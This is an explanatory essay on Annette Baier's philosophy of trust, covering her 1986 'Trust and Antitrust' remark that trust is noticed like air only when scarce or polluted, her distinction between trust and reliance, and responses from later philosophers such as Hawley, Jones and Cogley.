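# Annette Baier on trust as a climate, and why people notice trust only when it fails

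## Trusting, relying, and Baier's remark about air

People show trust when they leave something they care about within another person's reach and expect that person not to harm it. They do this all day, mostly without thinking about it. Annette Baier wrote in *Trust and Antitrust* (*Ethics*, 1986) that we live in a climate of trust as we live in an atmosphere, and that we "notice it as we notice air, only when it becomes scarce or polluted" (p. 234).

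Baier (1929–2012) was a New Zealander who studied at Otago and Oxford. She became known at the University of Pittsburgh as a feminist moral philosopher and a scholar of the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. In the obituary *Annette Baier 1929-2012*, Charles Pigden thought her biggest achievement was perhaps putting trust at the centre of moral philosophy.

The remark follows a series of examples, most of them about strangers. A traveller who asks for directions in a foreign city expects a stranger to give the right ones or admit to not knowing the way. Passengers fall asleep next to strangers on trains and planes. A reader alone with a stranger in the library stacks assumes that the stranger is looking for a book. We trust pilots, drivers and doctors with our lives and hardly feel that we are taking a risk. Baier even finds trust between enemies. Soldiers who raise a white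 flag trust the other side to hold its fire, and she says British burglars and police once trusted each other not to carry deadly weapons.

Baier puts her last two examples in the past tense. We used not to suspect that someone might have deliberately poisoned the food in the shops, and we used to trust day-care centres with our children. People in 1986 still bought the food and used the day-care centres, having little choice, but according to Baier they now did so "with suspicion and anxiety". Their outward behaviour was the same, but they had become aware of something they had been depending on all along. Baier then makes her remark about air.

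Just before comparing trust to air, Baier makes a weaker claim, that people generally become aware of a particular kind of trust "most easily after its sudden demise or severe injury". This allows for people who notice it earlier, such as the criminals and terrorists she has just mentioned. In her view, they have been far better than moral philosophers at telling forms of trust apart, because they are looking for one to exploit. A confidence trickster has to see the victim's trust while it is still intact. So the word "only" in her comparison with air is too strong even for its own paragraph. In *Trust*, her Tanner Lectures at Princeton, Baier (1991) again used the milder wording, saying trust has a "feel" that we acknowledge most easily when we miss it, for instance after moving from a friendly neighbourhood to a tense one. The newcomer notices the old neighbourhood's trust by contrast with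 the new one, even if nobody has betrayed anybody.

By a "climate" of trust Baier means the general expectation, in a society or a setting, that people in certain roles or situations will behave as they should. This expectation makes each particular act of trust easier. On page 245 she gives the example of a standard occupation, where people are already inclined to trust whoever turns up to do the job. According to the biographical note printed with her 1991 lectures, she thought her work on trust grew partly out of having lived in several such climates.

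### The image and the silence around it

Baier took the image of trust as an atmosphere from the philosopher Sissela Bok. The epigraph of Baier's article comes from a footnote in Bok's 1978 book *Lying*: "Whatever matters to human beings, trust is the atmosphere in which it thrives." Elsewhere in the book, Bok called trust a social good that deserves protection as much as the air we breathe and the water we drink. Both sentences are about the value of trust, and Baier added the idea that we fail to notice it.

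Baier accepted Bok's claim with some teasing, asking whether a rubber tree needs trust to thrive. In a way it does, since its owner must leave it with somebody when she travels. But Baier also pointed out that exploitation and conspiracy do well in an atmosphere of trust, just as justice and fellowship do, so it can be right to destroy trust. Her example in the 1991 lectures is a death squad whose members can rely on one another completely. Bok later qualified the comparison with air herself. In a passage from *Common Values* (1995), reproduced in The Dish's *Quote For The Day* (2010), she wrote that pure trust is no better for survival among people than pure oxygen would be in the Earth's atmosphere, and that most dealings between people need some distrust.

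Baier thought philosophers had been as inattentive to trust as everyone else. On page 232 she describes a "strange silence" about it in the tradition of moral philosophy she knew. She had looked for a general account of whom we should trust, in what way and why, but found none. Plato presumably expected his philosopher-kings to trust their underlings not to poison the wine, but he never discussed that trust as a virtue. A colleague, John Cooper, objected that this was ungenerous to Plato and Aristotle, who plainly took the value of trust for granted. Baier answered in a footnote that "taking for granted is a form of neglect".

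The charge is narrower than the word "silence" suggests. Baier knew that theologians had written about faith in God, John Locke about trust in governments, and many others about contracts, and on the next page she settled for "selective attention" as the better description. People outside philosophy had not neglected the topic. She cites the sociologist Bernard Barber, who remarked in 1983 that nearly everyone seemed to be talking about trust, and observes that he could name only two moral philosophers who were, Bok and John Rawls. Hume, her own hero, was a partial exception. In *Über Vertrauen*, a short report on a research year in Berlin in 1988–89, Baier credited him with the view that an important part of morality exists to extend and preserve a climate of trust.

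### Relying on a shop one no longer trusts

The customers who go on shopping after a poisoning lead Baier to distinguish reliance from trust, a distinction the rest of her account needs. To rely on a person or a thing is to count on them to behave in a certain way, for whatever reason. Trust is the narrower case of relying on somebody's good will, meaning their concern for us or for what we have left in their care. This is why Baier writes on page 234, "We can still rely where we no longer trust."

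Suppose someone has poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop, and the shop has since hired security guards. A customer with nowhere else to go may count on the guards to scare off the next poisoner. She is then relying on other people's fear, which would protect her just as well if they wished her harm. She may also count on the shopkeeper to take precautions because poisonings are bad for business. Here she is relying on his interest in profit, which requires no concern for her. But if she also believes he would hate to see a customer harmed, she still trusts him to that extent, even though she no longer trusts her fellow shoppers. Baier thinks such mixtures of trust and reliance are common. She adds that the shopkeeper's concern for his customers may last only as long as it does not interfere with his profits.

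Trust therefore takes more than depending on what other people think or feel. Baier lists comedians, advertisers, blackmailers, kidnappers and terrorists as people who need a particular response from others, such as an audience's laughter or a victim's fear, but do not trust them. In the 1991 lectures she adds that a wife who controls the money and has good spies can be quite sure of her husband's fidelity without trusting him at all. Similarly, if a man has given his bank a standing order to send a woman the same flowers every year on her birthday, she can be sure of getting them, but she could only be joking, rather sourly, if she said she trusted him to remember the date.

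Baier's famous example is Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours in Königsberg supposedly used him as a clock. If he slept in one day, Baier says on page 235, the neighbours might be disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down, still less betrayed them. He kept regular hours for his own purposes, and they merely made use of his regularity. Retellings usually have the neighbours setting their clocks by his daily walk, whereas Baier mentions only his "regular habits". The walk belongs to a popular portrait that *Kant's Life*, on the site Freunde Kants, likens to a caricature, since Kant made himself into something like a machine only in his later years. Baier's point holds either way, because it requires only someone whose regularity is not for the benefit of those who depend on it.

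The fitting reaction to a failure is therefore a sign of whether someone was trusting or only relying. Baier writes that those who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Carolyn McLeod's *Trust*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the contrast with an alarm clock, whose owner may be disappointed when it breaks but has not been betrayed by it. McLeod reports that most philosophers now agree with Baier that trust is reliance plus some extra factor, but disagree about what that factor is.

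Baier distinguishes trust from mere reliance by appeal to good will. One standard objection is that we seem able to trust strangers, much like those in her own examples, without supposing that they have any good will towards us. Baier left space for such cases by writing that the good will may be "minimal". On a train, it may be enough that the man in the next seat wishes a sleeping passenger no harm and would think it wrong to go through her bag. But good will then begins to cover almost any decent motive, and the philosopher Karen Jones, whom McLeod quotes, came to worry that so broad a notion is a "meaningless catchall".

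Baier placed being let down between disappointment and betrayal, but later writers have tended to drop this middle grade. Rowland Stout, in *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* (2022), complains that much of the literature treats every breach of trust as a betrayal and wrongly names Baier as the source of the idea. He points out that someone who asks a stranger the time and gets a wrong answer has misplaced her trust, but it would be odd for her to feel betrayed. A goalkeeper feels let down when a defender fails to cover the near post. A journal editor may be annoyed with an author who never delivers a promised paper, but may well feel betrayed if the author sends the paper to a rival journal, because in Stout's view the joint project depended on loyalty. Much of the trust in Baier's list, such as a traveller's trust in a stranger who gives directions, leads to a letdown when it fails, so anyone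 who looked for trust only where people feel betrayed would miss much of the climate she describes in her remark about air.

### What was there, and what its failure reveals

One question Baier's remark raises is whether what goes unnoticed is trust or only reliance. A customer who never thought about the food before the poisoning was certainly relying on its being safe. Whether she was trusting anyone is harder to say, because on Baier's account she must have been counting on good will, and it is unclear what a person is counting on when she has never considered the matter. Baier, who allows for "unconscious trust" (p. 235), would say that the customer may well have been trusting.

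Kant's neighbours show why that answer needs an argument. They too took something for granted, his regular habits, and would have noticed if those habits had failed one morning, yet by Baier's account they had never trusted him. Air is a plainer case. Everyone depends on it and few people think about it until it goes bad, but it has no good will to count on. Both trust and mere reliance can go unnoticed until something breaks, so this feature doesn't distinguish them.

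The other question is whether failure is a good way to find out about trust. Baier thought it was at least the usual way. She says on page 235 that we come to realise what trust involves "retrospectively and posthumously", after somebody has hurt us. This is part of her reason for starting her analysis with the risks of trusting and leaving the benefits for later. Accordingly, she first defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will".

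Customers learn from a poisoning how exposed they were. They learn less about what they had been counting on, because the poisoning would shock both a customer who believed in her neighbours' decency and one who had merely assumed that poisoners get caught. One contaminated jar also doesn't show how dangerous the other shelves are, though people may come to suspect all of them. Some victims learn nothing from a failure because they never find out about it. In the 1991 lectures, Baier warned of exploitation that can go unnoticed for long periods because it is "bland and friendly".

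People learn about trust unevenly from its failures, but Baier also had doubts about the obvious alternative, examining trust while it still works. On the last page of her 1986 article, she called trust a "fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots, even when it is healthy.

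## What trust is, according to Baier

Baier defines trust, in what she calls a "first approximation", as accepted vulnerability to ill will that is possible but not expected. She adds in brackets that a lack of good will is enough, so the definition also covers harm without malice. The truster doesn't need proof of good will. Baier says on page 235 that trust can be reasonable so long as there are no good grounds for expecting ill will or indifference.

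The word "accepted" caused misunderstanding because it sounds like a decision. In *Response to Olli Lagerspetz*, Baier (1997) explained that she meant an attitude that contrasts with anxiety or with resentment of one's situation, whether or not one could change it. She did not mean a voluntary act, like accepting an offer of marriage, and she said the truster need not picture possible betrayals. She compared herself to the woman who told George Bernard Shaw, who replied "Madam, you had better!", that she accepted the universe. In this sense, a passenger asleep on a train accepts her vulnerability just by being at ease.

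### Leaving things in other people's care

Baier argues on page 236 that we accept being vulnerable because we cannot create or look after most of what we value by ourselves. Her examples include health, reputation and children, as well as things that people can only have together, such as conversation, chamber music and political life. Anyone who helps us with these has to get close enough to be able to damage them.

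She therefore analyses trusting on the model of entrusting, an idea she takes from Locke. Her formula is "A trusts B with valued thing C," so we can ask what a person trusts somebody with, as well as whom she trusts. Baier warned that the formula would distort some cases, in which it is hard to find any C, but she expected it to help more than it hindered.

Naming C, the thing entrusted, also limits what B may do. A babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it has acted "in an untrustworthy way, however great his good will" (p. 236), because the parents left only the child in his care. Similarly, someone who confides her troubles to a friend trusts the friend to listen and to keep the confidence. If the friend tries to deal with the cause of the troubles without asking, she may be interfering. So B needs both good will and an understanding of what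 A has put in his care. Baier thinks normal people can pick up this understanding from cues.

The strangers in the library stacks are a harder case, since the reader does not hand them anything. Baier concludes that the reader trusts them with her "peace and safety here and now", and not with her safety in the long term. This is not quite the same as trusting them merely to leave her alone, because she would be grateful to a stranger who shoved her out of the way of toppling books, even if the shove hurt her. But suppose a stranger seized her from behind, frightened her, and explained with apparent sincerity that it was a lesson in being more careful. The reader would ask what business it was of the stranger's, even if the stranger meant well and was concerned for her safety. Baier therefore has to allow "looking after" a very weak sense in some cases.

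### Discretion and its abuse

A person trusted with something also has to decide how to look after it. Baier calls this freedom discretionary power, and she finds some of it in every case of trust. A reader for the journal *Ethics* objected that a child whose parent sends him to post a letter at the corner has no discretion at all. Baier replied in a footnote that the child might find the mailbox sealed, as people in Washington did on Inauguration Day. His parent trusts him to do the sensible thing in that case and bring the letter home rather than leave it on the ledge.

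Baier's example of a plumber shows how the parts fit together. Her drains are clogged, so the municipal drainage authority sends a man to clear them. She is A, he is B, and C is her drains and the safety of the house she has let him into. She is vulnerable because he could do the job badly or, in Baier's more extreme version, plant explosives to satisfy a grudge. She takes his expertise and his lack of ill will for granted. She also has to leave the method to him, because if she knew enough to list the acceptable ways of clearing a drain, she would be a competent plumber herself. He would be in much the same position if he sent his son to her course on the history of ethics.

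The discretion that lets the plumber help his customer also lets him deceive her. If he is careless, or deliberately works against her interests, he can pretend that whatever went wrong resulted from an honest decision. She may believe him and call him again. Baier therefore says on page 239 that the special danger in trusting is "vulnerability to not yet noticed harm, or to disguised ill will". This complicates her remark that we notice trust when it becomes scarce or polluted, since someone who abuses discretion skilfully can hide the pollution.

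Baier did not think we could remove the danger of trust and keep the benefit. Postmen in Greek villages and small Austrian towns used to read her mail and tell her the news as they handed it over. A postman that interested in other people's affairs could take up blackmail. But because these postmen knew her plans, they knew when she had moved and brought her mail to the new address without instructions.

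In her 1991 lectures, Baier described trusting as giving someone discretionary powers and being willing "to delay the accounting for a while" (p. 117). She illustrated this with John Updike's story "Trust Me", in which a father coaxes his three-year-old son Harold to jump into the deep end of a swimming pool, misses the catch and has to pull him out. The mother slaps the father. Harold grows up trusting his father and distrusting his mother, which the narrator finds unaccountable but Baier does not. Harold could count on his mother to attack anyone who endangered him, but kittens can count on their mother for the same thing, and Baier denies that trustworthiness is "just mechanical dependability". His father had acted out of affection and misjudged what the two of them could do. Baier makes a related complaint about university administrators who meet every financial crisis by cutting all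 departments equally. They are predictable, but they have stopped using the judgement the university relied on them for.

Trusters also need judgement to decide how much discretion to give and, when something goes wrong, whether there is anything to forgive. Baier observes on page 238 that trust breaks down fairly quickly when the truster is unforgiving and the trusted person cannot bear criticism.

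By the end of the article, Baier defines trust more fully as reliance on other people's "competence and willingness to look after, rather than harm," the things we care about and have left in their care (p. 259). These people may include "artificial" persons, such as firms and nations.

### Trust that nobody chose

Baier thought philosophers had gone wrong by looking only at adults like a plumber and his customer, who can judge each other's work and, up to a point, refuse to deal with each other. An infant depends completely on its parents' good will and can't look after anything it cares about without their help. Even so, infants who survive have usually trusted their parents enough to take the food they are offered. A species could not last if most of its newborns rejected the breast as if it might contain poison.

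Baier uses this to explain how trust can exist at all. Trust is much easier to maintain than to start, and it is never hard to destroy. If people began life in complete distrust, "it would appear a miracle that trust ever occurs" (p. 242). If they begin with a trust that nobody had to win from them, other forms of trust can grow out of it. The remaining task is to explain how people stop trusting, move their trust from one person to another, or come to trust someone more or less than before.

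According to Baier, adults cannot generally choose to trust. An adult who hears "Trust me!" either trusts the speaker already or wants to know why she should. If adults cannot trust at will, we can hardly suppose that infants do. Baier therefore accepted that if infant trust is the seed of all other trust, her theory must not make trusting require any concept or ability that a child lacks (p. 244).

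The argument from survival shows only that newborns must accept care. A sucking reflex would keep them alive just as well, and a reflex is not reliance on anybody's good will. Baier writes that infants are ready to "impute goodwill" to the powerful people around them, but this sounds like a thought about motives and so seems to conflict with her own constraint. In her 1997 reply, she considered whether even accepting that one is in another's power is too complex an attitude for a newborn.

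Her account is more convincing for a slightly older child, who may have reasons for confidence without having chosen to trust. The best reason, Baier says on page 243, is being loved, because loving parents count the child's good as part of their own and would hurt themselves by harming the child. A child who feels less loved than her siblings may still see that her parents care about her health and success, if only out of pride.

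### Promises and contracts

Promises let people start trusting at will, which infants and most adults cannot ordinarily do. Baier broadly follows Hume, who treated promising as an invention that lets people count on others who bear them no real kindness. Someone who makes a promise accepts the penalty of, in Hume's words, "never being trusted again in case of failure". Because of that penalty, a stranger can decide to accept her word. A contract also sets out what each side will do and what damages it will owe if it does not, so the parties can trust each other on a limited matter, for a limited time and at little risk.

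Baier called promises "a most ingenious social invention" (p. 246), but she thought them a poor model for trust in general. People can explicitly provide only for contingencies they have imagined. A householder doesn't ask a plumber to promise not to blow her up, and if he blew her up, the wrong would not be a breach of contract.

Promising also leaves room for discretion. In *The Merchant of Venice*, Shylock does not go back on his agreement, but by insisting on the letter of it he shows that he is not someone to trust with a promise. In Baier's more everyday example (p. 251), a friend who has promised to help her move house arrives and says he has left his suddenly ill mother to look after herself because he could not break his promise. Baier says she would feel "morally let down" and would accept no more promises from him.

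Promising also depends on trust that does not itself come from promises. Before people will rely on a stranger's promise to do something next month, they need some experience of trusting friends and family, enough trust in others to barter or shake hands, and a climate of trust in people who make promises. Baier says that once all this is in place, people easily ignore it and think promising is simpler than it is.

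Contracts work best between people of roughly equal power, each of whom can penalize the other for a breach. Slaves and young children are not in that position, and neither were wives in the long period when marriage gave a woman's property, work and sexual services to her husband, leaving her little to promise. The relationships that mattered most in such women's lives, with husbands, children and fellow workers, were mostly not freely chosen.

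### Why philosophers preferred contracts

In the section "The Male Fixation on Contract", Baier suggests why moral philosophers nevertheless took voluntary agreement between equals as their standard case. The great moral theorists were all men, and most of them had few dealings with women as adults. She exempts Hume, Hegel, Mill, Sidgwick and perhaps Bradley, and describes the others as "a collection of gays, clerics, misogynists, and puritan bachelors" (p. 248). She likens their view of morality to the rules of a men's club, where each member wants to read his *Times* in peace without anyone stepping on his gouty toes.

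Meanwhile, men were trusting women at home to bring up their children, to be honest about who had fathered them, and not to poison their food. Women's thoughts about this trust did not enter the tradition because women were not writing the treatises. The men who wrote them belonged to the group exploiting women's trustworthiness, so they had a motive to ignore the subject. Baier sees the same narrowness in her contemporaries' devotion to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a puzzle in which two people would both do better by cooperating than by betraying each other, but each gains by betraying whatever the other does.

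This history is a sketch, and Baier admits that her claims "need more defense than I have given them here". Hume was a bachelor too, but she exempts him because of the "strong-willed and manipulative women" in his life. Another of her arguments does not depend on anyone's biography. If obligations come from voluntary agreements, it is hard to explain why a woman should be responsible for a child she did not choose to conceive, yet liberal societies have expected her to be. Parents also don't look after children as their half of a bargain. A father who knows that he or his child will die within ten years owes the child the same care in the meantime, even though he can't expect the child's help in old age (p. 244).

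A contract theorist can accept Baier's points about infants and plumbers and still hold that a relationship is fair if the people in it would agree to it as free equals. That is a way of judging trust, and it does not require trust to begin in agreements. Baier's own moral test is whether trust would survive each side's knowing what the other relies on. This was close enough to the contract theorist's test that a reader for the journal accused her of returning to contracts. She does establish the more modest point that trust in contracts is a "limit case", in which people take fewer risks for the sake of lesser goods, and that a philosopher who studies only that case will miss most of what people do when they trust.

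### Good will and commitment

Critics have mostly attacked the good-will condition. One objection is that we may trust strangers without ever having considered their good will. Another is that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting her, as the philosopher Richard Holton pointed out in 1994. Zac Cogley, in *Trust and the Trickster Problem*, develops this point with the example of the fraudulent financier Bernie Madoff. Suppose Madoff tells a potential investor that a great opportunity will be lost without her money, and that he is counting on her. He expects her good will to persuade her. If she refuses, he may be disappointed, but it would be unreasonable for him to feel betrayed, which suggests that he never trusted her.

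Baier's three-place form gives part of an answer. Madoff has not left anything he cares about in the investor's care, since he wants her to leave something in his. But this would not cover a trickster who had to leave something he valued with his victim for a time. Cogley proposes that a truster must also believe that the other person owes her good will. This excludes Madoff, who knows that his victims owe him none. Cogley finds the clearest cases of trust in friendship, romance and parenthood, though, and the proposal is less plausible for Baier's other examples. A passenger dozing beside a stranger may think that he owes her some minimal decency, but a baby has no idea what anyone owes it.

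Karen Jones had tried another addition in 1996, that the truster also expects the trusted person to be moved by the thought that somebody is counting on her. This helps explain why trust can be unwelcome. As McLeod explains, people who resent being trusted mind that others are counting on them, not that others think well of their good will. But Cogley argues that the addition does not solve the Madoff case, because a trickster may expect exactly this response from his victim.

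The philosopher Katherine Hawley defined trust without reference to good will. Jonathan Tallant (2022), in *Trusting What Ought to Happen*, quotes her 2014 definition, which says that we trust people to do something when we believe they have a commitment to do it and rely on them to meet it. We distrust them when we believe they have the commitment but do not rely on them to meet it.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* includes Hawley's example of a colleague who misjudges quantities and regularly brings too much lunch to work. Hawley eats the leftovers and comes to rely on them, but she is not trusting the colleague to feed her. In a second version, the two enjoy eating together, the colleague describes the next day's lunch, and Hawley says how much she is looking forward to it. If no lunch arrives, she may reasonably feel betrayed. The colleague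 could be equally kind in both versions, so the commitment seems to make the difference.

Hawley also thought that a theory of trust should make sense of distrust. Tallant retells her case of an honourable opponent who campaigns to have her imprisoned for imaginary crimes. He bears her ill will and she cannot rely on him to help her, yet she need not distrust him, because he is entirely honest about what he is doing. Hawley used the case against a different theory, but it is awkward for any account that treats distrust as the expectation of ill will. Baier's best reply is that we always trust someone with something in particular. Hawley can trust her opponent with the truth without trusting him with her liberty, much as soldiers trust an enemy to respect a white flag but expect him to keep fighting.

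Hawley's definition also has counterexamples. Tallant imagines Elizabeth, who has ordered food for an important dinner. She learns that the delivery company is sincere but incompetent when it is too late to make other plans. She still believes that the company has a commitment to deliver on time and still relies on it, but she no longer trusts it. Tallant suggests that we trust people when we believe that they ought to do something and would do it if called upon. McLeod reports a case from Andrew Kirton about an enlisted man whose navy ship had sunk. He trusted his rescuers to ignore their duty to save the officers first, since the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats while the enlisted men were struggling in the water. The rescuers did their duty, and he felt betrayed.

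Kirton's rescuers, like the friend who left his sick mother to keep his promise, did what they were committed to do when the situation called for judgement. Hawley could answer that the friend was at least trustworthy about moving house, since on her view it is enough to act in accordance with the commitment, whatever the motive. For Baier the motive matters because the trusted person has discretion. On page 254 she discusses a husband who concludes that only fear of punishment keeps his wife to her duties. If he has any sense, Baier says, he will reduce his wife's discretion over the children to almost nothing, because his wife could use it to work against him unseen.

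Commitment may therefore be enough where the truster can easily tell whether someone has done the job, as with a lunch or a parcel. But a patient cannot tell a surgeon in advance exactly what his commitment requires, and may not be able to check afterwards whether he met it. She has to count on his wanting to do well by her, or at least on his caring about the work. Hawley could say that the surgeon has a commitment to use his judgement well, since she counts commitments that are implicit or that come with a role. But then "commitment" risks covering almost any expectation, as critics complain that "good will" covers almost any decent motive.

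### Plain trust

Baier had doubts about the three-place form. She writes on page 258 that there are people we would not trust with anything, and that this is not because we have considered each thing we might leave with them and decided against it. It seems that we must trust a person before we will trust him with anything in particular. She thought there was some truth in this "which my account has not captured". In an earlier version of the article, she had said that the ghost of "plain trust" haunted her account of "fancy" trust, in which there is always some C, and she now thought it should continue to do so.

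Most of Baier's examples are of plain distrust. Soldiers facing some enemies may think it safer to fight to the death than to raise a white flag. People at the bottom of an unjust society may be wise to entrust nothing to those above them, although they usually have to leave what they care about exposed and act as if they trusted them. Baier kept the three-place form because such total conflicts of interest are rare. The form also lets us find matters on which we can trust people whose interests partly conflict with ours.

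Others have taken plain trust to be the basic kind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Faulkner used Baier's constraint about infants to argue against her. A baby trusts its mother without thinking about what it trusts her with, so if all other trust develops from infant trust, trust must begin as a relation between two people only. Jacopo Domenicucci and Holton compare trust with love, pointing out that hardly anyone would analyse Antony's love for Cleopatra as love of her *for* something. Hawley, by contrast, treated plain trust as relying on someone to fulfil whatever commitments she may have.

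Baier could reply to Faulkner that her constraint limits what the baby has to think, not how an observer may describe its trust. An observer can say that the baby trusts its mother with its food and safety, even though the baby could not. This reply works less well for the climate of trust, because a climate is not a relationship between one A and one B, and Baier concedes that she had looked at relationships "one by one". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust* mention a similar complaint by Jones, who argued in 2004 that three-place accounts leave out a "basal trust" that terror often undermines. Before the poisonings, Baier's shoppers did not suspect one another, but they had not put their safety in the hands of any particular fellow customer.

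## Why trust usually goes unnoticed

Baier describes trust as something we are "so familiar with that we scarcely notice its presence" (1986, p. 233). Familiarity cannot be the whole explanation, because people are just as familiar with their jobs and relatives and think about them constantly. The rest of her explanation can be pieced together from scattered remarks, though she never sets it out as an argument.

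People notice their own attitudes when they decide to adopt them, have to put them into words, or have reason to question them. They seldom decide to trust, and they seldom need to mention trust while it is going well. So they usually notice their trust when something, most often an injury, makes them question it.

Baier does not state the premise about how people become aware of their attitudes, but she needs something like it. The argument better supports her milder claim, that we notice trust most easily after an injury, than the claim that we notice it only when something is wrong with it. Other things can also make people notice trust. While Baier was revising her 1991 lectures at a study centre in Bellagio, Italian soldiers with machine guns patrolled the grounds against a terrorist threat. None of the residents had betrayed the others, but in a footnote she calls the peace there "instructive"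 for her work, because the residents' easy trust in one another went with an apparent distrust of all outsiders.

### Trust without a beginning

Baier modelled trust on entrusting, which suggests a moment of handing something over. On page 240 she warns that the model is misleading here, because people rarely decide to trust and their trust often has "no definite initiation of any sort". A woman who gives her neighbour a spare key can say which day she gave it to him, but probably not when she began to trust him enough to do so.

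According to Baier, speaking of unconscious or unchosen agreements strains the concept of an agreement, but speaking of "automatic and unconscious trust" does not strain the concept of trust (p. 245). Two people who sign a contract know about it, because each had to do something. A philosopher who takes contracts as the standard case will therefore be studying trust that people have already noticed. The philosopher Adrian Piper, in *Baier's Hume*, traces Baier's silence about choice and deliberation to her starting point, trust that nobody chose. "Silence" is a little strong, since Baier says that a truster needs good judgement about whom to trust, but she gives deliberation no part in how trust usually starts.

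The trusted person may be unaware of the trust as well. Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit would not count such cases as trust, because they hold that someone who trusts another person makes it clear to that person that she is counting on him. McLeod points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that such a theory is incomplete if Baier is right that people are often trusted without knowing it. But Baier admits in a footnote that she has blurred the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between trusting and merely taking for granted.

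People also have little reason to talk about trust that is going well. In the 1991 lectures Baier says "healthy trust rarely needs to declare itself", and she treats "Trust me!" and "I am trusting you" as danger signals (p. 113). Someone who says "I am trusting you and don't you forget it!" is probably relying on her power to punish. If Baier is right, people hear the word "trust" from those close to them mostly when it is already in some doubt.

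### The order in which people become aware

Baier describes a "natural order" in which people become conscious of trusting (p. 236). Her example of a passenger asleep on a train can illustrate this order. At first the passenger dozes off. Next she realises that the man beside her could go through her bag, but is confident that he won't. Later she sees why she is taking this particular risk, perhaps because she cannot stay awake all night. Eventually she may consider what people generally gain and lose by being willing to sleep among strangers. Baier adds that the ultimate point of trusting "may be the last thing we come to realize".

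The point of trusting can become clear so late because people don't need a purpose in order to trust. Somebody who buys a lock wants to keep thieves out and can say so. The passenger gets a night's sleep by trusting her neighbour, but she did not trust him or her for that reason. Baier appeals to this order, in which trust comes first and its point becomes clear later, when she denies that her definition, with its emphasis on vulnerability, shares Thomas Hobbes's preoccupation with people's power to strike one another.

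Baier offers no evidence that people go through these stages, and some do not begin with the first. In 1991 she says it is only sensible to arrange to phone a new babysitter during the evening (p. 122), and parents who do this are aware of a risk from the start. McLeod notes that people tend to ask "Ought I to trust?" when they cannot take trustworthiness for granted, and gives victims of abuse, immigrants and travellers as examples. The order more plausibly describes a whole life. Baier says that a child's trust later becomes "self-conscious, controlled, monitored, critical, pretended" (p. 245). It may end in wariness, or in a more discriminating trust that includes trusting one's own judgement of other people.

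The order also fits awkwardly with her statement that we come to realise what trust involves "retrospectively and posthumously". In the second stage, the passenger knows about the risk and still thinks it a good one. She would probably not think so if she had just woken to find her purse gone. The order therefore describes people who become aware of their trust while it is intact. On page 235, Baier mentions someone who does this and "intentionally continues" to trust. By her own account, then, an injury can make people aware of trust but is not necessary.

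### How a climate of trust forms

Travellers have to think about whom to trust partly because they do not know the local customs. Baier says that an adult's ability to trust depends on knowledge of custom as well as past experience, and that adults trust more readily where there is already a climate of trust of the relevant sort (p. 245). She attributes such climates mainly to social institutions.

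The simplest case is the presumption that anyone who holds a standard job can be trusted. A householder may check that the man at the door is the plumber, but she does not then ask whether plumbers can be trusted. Baier says that property creates a similar presumption, because it too gives people rights and duties. She gives no example, but a diner who hangs up his coat in a restaurant does not need each of the other guests to agree to leave it there.

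With promises, the initial presumption is against trusting a self-interested stranger, and only a promise that has been offered and accepted reverses it (p. 246). A promise therefore makes people think about trust, at least briefly, whereas an established job lets them trust without doing anything special.

Baier's phrase "of that sort" matters because one society can have several climates. A job can also create a presumption of distrust, as with the second-hand-car salesman in her lectures, whom people distrust "just because that is what he is" (p. 139).

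To rely on a climate of trust, people need signs of who holds which role, but they seldom examine them. Travellers hand their passports to whoever is sitting in the right sort of booth at a border, without suspecting that he might be a terrorist in disguise. Baier says that we trust "uniforms, badges, and framed certificates on professionals' walls", although these are all fairly easy to fake (p. 147). She finds the same habit at home, where people get into bed without checking that the sleeping shape is their spouse. She thinks we would go mad if we could not take many appearances on trust. She also quotes an old formula from Cicero, in which a speaker hopes not to be deceived and defrauded through trusting the person addressed, and suggests that we should perhaps say it to the uniforms as much as to the people wearing them.

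The philosopher Margaret Urban Walker later described something similar as "zones of default trust". In a passage from her book *Moral Repair* (2006), quoted in *Trust in Future IT Environments*, she explains that people feel relatively safe in such a zone without believing they are completely protected. They know what to expect and from whom, and they know "what is normal and what is out of place". This adds to Baier's account, because someone who knows what is normal may be alerted by an official in the wrong place or an odd request before any harm has happened.

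People also strengthen a climate of trust by relying on it. Baier borrows the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that trust, like the ability to speak a foreign language, improves with use and is lost without it. Trust and similar habits "wear thick not thin, by constant use" (p. 168). For example, a child already trusts its parents' eyes and gestures, and the parents use that trust to teach the child to talk. Speech then makes many other kinds of cooperation possible. The comparison with air does not cover this, because breathing does not produce more air.

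Constant use strengthens trust but also makes it harder to notice. Baier's examples are smiles, shrugs and handshakes, on which our more deliberate acts of trust depend. She says we are so used to them that "it takes a Darwin to get us to notice them". Charles Darwin noticed them by studying how people and animals express emotion, so this is another case where noticing did not require an injury.

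### Webs of trust

"Trust comes in webs, not in single strands," Baier says in the lectures (p. 134), and breaking one strand can tear the whole web. Her example is a postman who has always brought her letters to the door, up a long drive she shares with two neighbours. One day he begins leaving them in the box at the end of the drive. If a neighbour's wolfhound has bitten him, she will forgive him. But suppose every other delivery person does the same, including those who know nothing of the dog, and they continue after the dog and its owners move away. For a while they still deliver to the other two houses. Baier would suspect that the service has declined because she does not complain, and she expects her neighbours' service to decline soon too.

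The story shows how hard it can be to interpret a failure once someone has noticed it. The letters might be in the box because of a dog bite, laziness, or Baier's own willingness to put up with poor service. She observes that people sometimes break off friendly relations with us because of what someone else in the same web has done, which can make the break seem mysterious.

Webs of trust also connect people who never think about one another. Baier says that even good marriages need working courts, schools and banks in the background (p. 118). The political theorist Patti Tamara Lenard similarly distinguishes citizens' horizontal trust in one another from their vertical trust in government. According to *Finding Trust in Government*, she thinks a state has a climate of trust only if both are present. Baier's shoppers could lose only horizontal trust if they came to suspect their fellow customers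 but still trusted the food inspectors.

Baier acknowledged that her 1986 account dealt poorly with such networks, although they help explain why so much trust goes unnoticed. People can keep an eye on a friend or a plumber, but they have no similar way to watch the arrangements that make it reasonable to let the plumber in.

### Scarce air and polluted air

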